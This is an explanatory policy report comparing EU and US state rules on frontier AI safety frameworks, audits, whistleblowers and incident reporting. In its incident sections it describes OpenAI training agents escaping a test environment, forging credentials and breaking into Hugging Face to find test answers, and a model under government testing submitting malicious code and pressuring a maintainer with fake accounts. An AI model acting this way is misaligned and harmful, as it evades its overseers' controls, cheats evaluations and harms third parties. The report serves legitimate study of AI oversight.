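The company gets the extra three weeks for the full report only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim version must include the argument for release but can leave out most of the evaluation results, so the public may be using a model before the AI Office has seen them. The company doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

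A company can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must not introduce materially different risk scenarios. A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model would often qualify. The company then doesn't need an outside evaluation, six-monthly updates or a published summary of the model's report.

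The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material.

### What the state laws require

American state law puts publication first. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

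1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
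6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight

New York requires the same ten topics, and Illinois will require a largely similar framework from 2028. METR describes New York's framework requirement as more detailed than California's, but Gluck compared the two clause by clause and found only a change of verb: a New York framework must describe how the developer "handles" each topic rather than how it "approaches" it. A court might read "handles" as requiring more about actual practice. The change gives little reason to expect a much longer document, though New York's regulator could ask for more through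 rules.

A framework can cover all ten topics and still commit the company to very little. Under the fifth, for example, a company might write that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful. Gluck observes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. METR argues that Illinois's law does require risk assessments, because developers must publish summaries of them. This argument is convincing but limited, because those assessments are the ones that the developer's own framework calls for.

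None of the ten topics includes a duty to withhold a dangerous model. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it didn't make this a requirement for releasing a model.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Companies can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. A substantially modified model also needs a new report, but under the sixth topic each developer explains how it decides what counts as substantial.

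Developers can redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The public may therefore be able to read most of a framework published under California's rules, but only a summary of one under the EU's. The AI Office routinely receives a signatory's entire framework, whereas Californian officials do not routinely see what a company redacts.

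Two further duties give the published text legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. A frontier developer of any size must not mislead people about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If a chief executive told an interviewer that a model couldn't help anyone make a nerve agent, after reading test results showing that it could, the company would have broken this rule. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be a violation.

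A company can change its framework shortly before a release that the old version would have blocked. The section doesn't expressly require it to publish the change before releasing the model, as long as it meets the 30-day deadline. However, a court might hold the company to the version on its website on the day of release.

### Which risks the documents must cover

The two systems use similar headings, but the details differ enough to affect what a developer has to test.

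| Risk | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including ones that people direct | Attacks by a model with no meaningful human involvement |
| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
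| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other crimes | Not listed separately | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone |
| Unlisted risks | The developer must look for them | Outside the definition |
| Minimum harm | None stated | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

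A company could write one framework for all four jurisdictions by starting from the European list and adding autonomous crime, but its commitments wouldn't all have the same force. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If the company published a commitment to test for political manipulation and then ignored it, California's Attorney General probably couldn't enforce it as part of the framework, but the AI Office could ask why the company hadn't followed it.

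### Who sets the limit

Neither the Code nor the state laws set a level of risk or capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The Code comes closer, because it requires the developer to define measurable tiers, add a safety margin and justify the result to a regulator that can disagree. The state laws require the developer to describe its thresholds and then follow them.

How much a safety framework binds a company depends on how the company words its promises. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that can withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). If OpenAI gave hundreds of employees unmonitored access to a dangerous model with no safeguards, it would struggle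 to argue that it had followed this clause, which expressly covers insiders.

Suppose instead that OpenAI tested its safeguards thoroughly and released the model after finding that skilled attackers got past them once in 200 attempts. Whether that breaks the promise depends on what "robust" means, and the clause gives no figure. If the framework set a limit of one success in 1,000 attempts, the breach would be obvious. But such a figure would also make it easier for the Attorney General to prove a violation, so SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to prefer "robust".

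*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, measures how common such vagueness is. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

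The team also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the widest and the easiest to close, because companies can copy arrangements that banks and airlines already use. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The Code doesn't require such an officer, but a company must have an independent executive who monitors risk, among other conditions, to be presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Even the highest scores for analysis are low, and this is harder to fix, partly because nobody has developed some of the methods needed.

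Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, or wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development. Several measured the risk from their models relative to what competitors had already released. This lets standards fall across the industry, because each dangerous release makes the next one look less significant.

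The scores are better evidence about the frameworks' wording than about safety. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. They also took their criteria from earlier work led by one of their co-authors, and another team might weight those criteria differently. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, so the ratings are also becoming out of date. Even so, the most important finding for these laws, which doesn't depend on exact percentages, is that a court or regulator can't easily show that a company broke its framework if the framework leaves the decision to the company's discretion.

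Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism of European enforcement in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That claim is too strong for signatories, because the Code requires them to justify their acceptance criteria, explain how they decided to proceed, and keep track of key decisions for the AI Office to inspect. Her criticism is stronger for comparisons between companies. GovAI finds that developers' biological evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office may receive several well-argued reports and still struggle to tell which model is the most dangerous.

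### Models used inside the company

Companies often use their best models internally before outsiders can. Delaney and colleagues document that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Models at this stage may have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and some employees use versions without the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model or a malicious employee could sabotage safety research or copy the model's weights out of the company.

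California and New York require a large developer to cover internal use in its framework and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The statute doesn't set a length or level of detail for the summary, so a single page reporting that the company assessed the risk and found it low might well be enough.

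For signatories in the EU, the Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use of its model. The model report must describe how the company has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and the security rules cover sabotage by models as well as by people. The main weakness is that the report isn't due until the company puts the model on the market, so a model it only uses internally never requires one. The company's framework should still cover such a model, but whether the AI Act applies to purely internal use is open to dispute.

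Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report that companies could use in California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For misbehaviour by the model itself, the company would give evidence of means (how well the model performs at AI research), motive (how it behaves in tests designed to tempt it into misconduct) and opportunity (which systems it can reach and how it is monitored when it does). The company would cover malicious employees in the same way, but in a confidential annex, because a public account of its defences could help someone get past them.

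The trigger in this proposal matters more than the format, because six weeks of internal use can begin and end between two quarterly summaries. A state would then learn of the risks only after the company had released the model.

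## Getting the developer's claims checked by outsiders

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to having outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. California and New York only require large developers to disclose to what extent, if any, they used outsiders.

Specialists evaluate a model by testing it directly, for instance by trying to get it to help with a pathogen. Auditors instead read the developer's records and question its staff to find out whether it did what it said it would. A developer that promised very little could therefore pass an audit even if its model was dangerous. Commentary on the laws sometimes confuses the two. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, but the statute requires an audit of the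 developer's compliance and does not require the auditor to run the model.

Governments also test some models. CAISI in the US and Britain's AI Security Institute do so by agreement with developers, while the EU's AI Office can demand access to models.

### Outside evaluation in the EU, California and New York

A signatory of the Code must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own testers, and must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise it could train the next version on those inputs and make the model look safer than it is.

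The first exception covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer". The second applies when the company searched early for qualified outside evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for risks such as large-scale manipulation, so companies may need the second exception quite often. The AI Office will have to judge whether they searched hard enough.

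A large developer in California or New York can lawfully disclose that it used no outsiders to check its claims. Californian officials don't routinely see what a company redacts, and no outsider has to check the redacted material for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify the results, which is generous about the verification. The report does conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

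### The audits that California and New York dropped

Both states considered going further by requiring yearly audits. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required them from 2026. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 revived the requirement with a start date of 2030, but lawmakers removed it in September, shortly before they passed the bill. The RAISE Act included the requirement when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, but they removed the requirement before the legislature voted in June.

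Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release shouldn't be the only judge of whether it kept its safety promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise contrasts "self-reported compliance" elsewhere with independent verification in Illinois. Opponents answer that frontier safety has no equivalent of the accounting rules financial auditors use, that few firms could do the audits, and that every audit gives more people access to valuable secrets.

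Some people who worry a great deal about AI risk share part of this doubt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outside checking is valuable but fears that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify.

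Her objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against an audit of the developer's conduct. An accountant with no view on loss of control can still establish whether a promised test took place before release.

### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. A start-up whose 2027 revenue makes it a large developer on 1 January 2028 would have until 31 March. The company must retain an auditor every year, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly sets no deadline for finishing the work. Since the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, auditors will have little conduct to review at first, and a full year's findings may not appear until 2029.

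The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The developer can still choose its auditor and replace one it finds too strict, because the act has no licensing scheme and doesn't require developers to rotate firms. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditing firm may sell the developer other services.

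The act gives the auditor strong access rights, which cover all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. In return, the company can impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying.

The report must state whether the company "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. It must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements in response. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other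 sections of the act, so the auditor has to examine them only to the extent that the framework covers them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the redactions the act permits, such as those protecting trade secrets. But the act exempts from freedom of information requests any unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some of them.

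A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence, so the company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, withdraw a model or delay the next one. But failing to follow its own framework is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue. The audit's main legal effect is to give the Attorney General a signed account of the breach, whereas California's Attorney General would have to learn of it from a leak, an incident or an investigation.

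Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead of the state act, but the state can designate one only if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those the state act requires.

### Checking a single promise

A company's framework might say, "A member of staff reviews every high-severity alert from the monitoring of our internal AI agents within 24 hours." This is a good promise by the standards of these documents because it sets a specific deadline.

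The auditor would first need the company's definition of "high-severity" and a history of every change to it. If staff raised the threshold in June and the number of alerts fell by half, the company could have kept its promise by making it cover fewer alerts. The auditor would then need the full alert log, with the time of each alert and each review, taken straight from the monitoring system. A spreadsheet prepared for the audit wouldn't be enough, because someone could have left out unfavorable cases.

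The auditor can then draw a random sample of reviews. If 5% of reviews were late, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were late, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Reading the reviewers' notes also matters, because a reviewer could meet the deadline by closing 40 alerts in two minutes without reviewing them.

The hardest part is finding what the log leaves out. A team that ran its agents outside the monitoring system would generate no alerts and so no late reviews. To check whether the monitoring covered every agent, the auditor needs to compare the monitored runs with a list of agent runs from an independent source, such as records of computing use.

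All this would show that the company did what it said it would, but an evaluation is needed to test whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor could find that every alert was reviewed on time even in a system with vulnerabilities like these.

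Raw records matter even when a company's conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which also saw non-public material, found that Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a "no" and that the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because its own evaluations and other later evidence supported that conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

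### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest outside check on a frontier developer so far was voluntary. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. These staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the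 unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark evidence was a composite score from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

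Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in a note at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

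METR also disclosed its own possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An auditor under SB 315 would have a right to the documents but would face a similar pressure, because the client decides whether to hire it again.

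The assessment's most important findings concerned Anthropic's own reporting. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

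In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's wording was arithmetically defensible, because if AI caused 80% of a doubling, its share on a simple split is a factor of about 1.8, which is below two. A court would probably not call the sentence materially false, and the good-faith exception in the state laws would also help the company. But the public version left out the doubt that made the number important, and an outsider could discover this only by reading both versions. SB 315 would guarantee that an auditor could compare them. The published audit might still omit the comparison, because Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence fits the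 act's trade secrets exception fairly well.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things an auditor wouldn't know to ask for. The four jurisdictions protect them in different ways, partly through AI laws and partly through older employment law.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act | SB 53 | General labour law; the RAISE Act adds nothing | SB 315 and the state's general Whistleblower Act |
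| Who it covers | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and contractors | The same risk staff under SB 315; employees generally under the older act |
| Internal channel | Required at companies with 50 or more workers | Anonymous channel at large developers | The RAISE Act requires none | Anonymous channel at large developers |
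| Can the employee sue? | Yes, under national law | Yes | Yes | Only under other laws |

California and Illinois have nearly the same procedure for internal reporting. In both states, a large developer must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that set the Illinois act apart.

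Illinois offers weaker remedies. SB 315 forbids retaliation but does not list it among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and it gives private individuals no right to sue. A safety researcher fired for going to the Attorney General would have to rely on the older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 expressly preserves.

The California and Illinois laws protect an employee from punishment for reporting a reasonable belief that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This matters where the law lets a company release a model that its own staff think is too dangerous. But the laws cover only risk staff, so an engineer on the training team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on general employment law.

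Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 315 lists state and federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the company's outside auditor.

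## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Developers also have to report some failures themselves. In California, New York and Illinois, an incident usually becomes reportable only after it has injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious cyberattack by their model even if it injures nobody. The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California said its law didn't require a report.

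### What counts as an incident

The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) sets out in four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
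- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the model does this in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the second part probably requires harm on that scale. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed three people, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident. Only the deception clause covers warning signs that have harmed no one.

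California defines the term differently in two codes. The definition in *Labor Code section 1107*, part of the whistleblower rules, also counts property damage from stolen weights, but it doesn't apply to developers' reports.

The EU sets a lower threshold for reporting. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to even one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025, a copy of the official text) adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a person or the model itself.

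A signatory might dispute that addition, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions and the Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. It could argue that a break-in causing none of the listed harms isn't a serious incident. That argument would be awkward for a company that had agreed to a deadline for reporting such breaches, and any theft of personal data would probably qualify anyway as a breach of fundamental rights law.

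### Deadlines and when the clock starts

| Regime | Incident | Deadline | Clock starts when | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | same | same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | same | same |
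| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | same | same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | the developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
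| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | the developer discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The Code allows departures from its deadlines in exceptional circumstances. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Companies that haven't signed have no fixed deadline, but Article 55 requires them to report "without undue delay".

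CSIS contrasts a flat 72-hour deadline in New York with deadlines in California that depend on severity, but the current text of the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also has the 24-hour rule. In all three states, that rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that has got into a hospital's systems but hasn't yet hurt anyone. The danger is imminent, but without an injury the loss of control isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer would have to report it under these laws only if the deception clause applied.

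The reporting periods start at different points, which matters in large companies, where evidence of an incident may be split between teams. In Illinois, the period starts once the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has put the facts together. New York's law gives two starting points joined by "or", and the cautious reading is that the earlier one counts. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves more room to argue that a company discovers an incident only when someone there recognises it as one.

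A state report can be short, covering in all three states the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Code requires an account of the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

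The public won't see the state reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information requests. Each state will instead publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also send in reports, but officials don't have to review them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when AI agents in training runs found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, though many were supposed to work alone and offline. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July, the people who handled the resulting security incident didn't know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. They rebuilt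 the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July the agents were online again. Many were stuck on a very hard hacking test and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and many credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

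Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that the company did not know which model the attack used.

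OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. A week later it added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The report on what had happened since May followed on 26 August.

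### Why California's threshold was not met

California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident easily support that conclusion. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it caused neither. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, a kind of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but a limited theft of data falls far short of the billion-dollar damage threshold. OpenAI hasn't reported any theft of model weights, and a theft wouldn't have counted without death or bodily injury either.

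The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require an injury. According to OpenAI, agents forged administrator credentials inside the company's own network, which is deceptive in the ordinary sense. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had set the models a hacking test but hadn't designed it to find out whether they would attack OpenAI. As for increased catastrophic risk, the company itself called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

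There are decent arguments that the incident did not have to be reported. A forged credential deceives a computer, and a court might require that a model mislead people, for instance by lying about what it had done. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than causing mass casualties. The state's reading is defensible, but a cautious developer would have filed a report anyway.

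A report under California's rules might have added little, because the deadline, counting from 20 July, would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois would have set a deadline of 23 July, but neither law was in force, and their definitions raise the same doubts. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the hack in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

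### What the EU Code required

OpenAI has signed the Code, and a break-in that gave its agents administrator-level control of another company's servers is surely a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, so the first report was due by 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, an update was due by 22 August.

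Two points are open to argument. The first is whether the rules covered the research model, which was never on the market, because it is unclear how far the AI Act reaches models that a company only uses internally. However, the Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which weakens this objection, and the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol weakens it further. The second is whether the reporting period should have started earlier. Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services by 26 June, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. If that access was already a serious breach, and if what the team had noticed in May counts as the company's knowledge, a report was due by 10 July, the day the agents started on Hugging Face.

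Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because a company can publish a blog post on the second day and send its report on the fifth. The Code also directs reports to the AI Office and national authorities, not to members of parliament.

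According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The Commission would have had less need to ask if the companies had sent full reports.

Under the Code, signatories should also watch the news, social media and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm, and make it easy for outsiders to alert them. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The provision is sensible because a victim will often be the first to notice an attack like this.

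### A model's act during a government test

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

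The state laws require the developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, no matter who is running the model at the time. If this incident had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it in California, and the institute would have had no duty because it didn't develop the model. But the incident almost certainly didn't qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the deception clause covers only deception of the frontier developer, while Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive a member of the public. These laws therefore treat that deception as less serious than the same deception of Anthropic's own staff.

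Under the Code, Anthropic would again be the one to report, within five days of learning that its model was involved. It might depend on the institute, which the Code doesn't bind, to learn this. Whether there was anything to report depends on whether malicious code that did no harm counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach" or only an attempted one. An attempt looks more like what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses individually, but a serious incident report must include data on any that seem connected to that incident.

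### Where to set the threshold

A threshold based on injury keeps the number of reports small and makes it fairly easy to tell when one is due, but the authorities hear about a new kind of failure only after it has hurt someone. OpenAI's models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they got into Hugging Face. A rule that required a report whenever a model escaped its test environment would have applied then. An emergency office with few AI specialists might have done nothing with the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the people handling the July outage might then have understood what was happening.

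It is just as easy to make a reporting rule too broad. OpenAI's review found that agents searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools more and more often as one training run went on. Suppose a developer runs a million training and test tasks a month, and its models do something like this in one task in a thousand. If every case were reportable, the state would receive a thousand reports a month from that company alone, and a serious incident would be hard to spot among them. The rule would also penalise careful monitoring, because companies that look for near misses would have more to report than companies that don't.

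Fear of the consequences can also discourage reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but expresses doubt that this will hold in practice.

California faced a similar problem with driverless cars. Companies testing them used to report every time the car left autonomous mode, even for routine or precautionary reasons. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the new rule covers only cases where a test driver takes over because a fault stops the system from driving reliably. This removes the routine reports but still covers faults that don't cause a crash. A frontier AI rule could do the same by requiring a report when a model gets past a security control and reaches a system it had no permission to use. Lesser events could go into a periodic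 summary.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act came fairly close to this. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it counted four kinds of event as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, the escape of its weights and the critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have qualified. The amendments of March 2026 replaced that text with California's definition. The vetoed SB 1047 had a very similar list to New York's original, which lends some support to Senator Wiener's view, reported by Pho, that signing the narrower law instead was a mistake.

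Illinois also adopted the narrow definition, in SB 315. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That was four days before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

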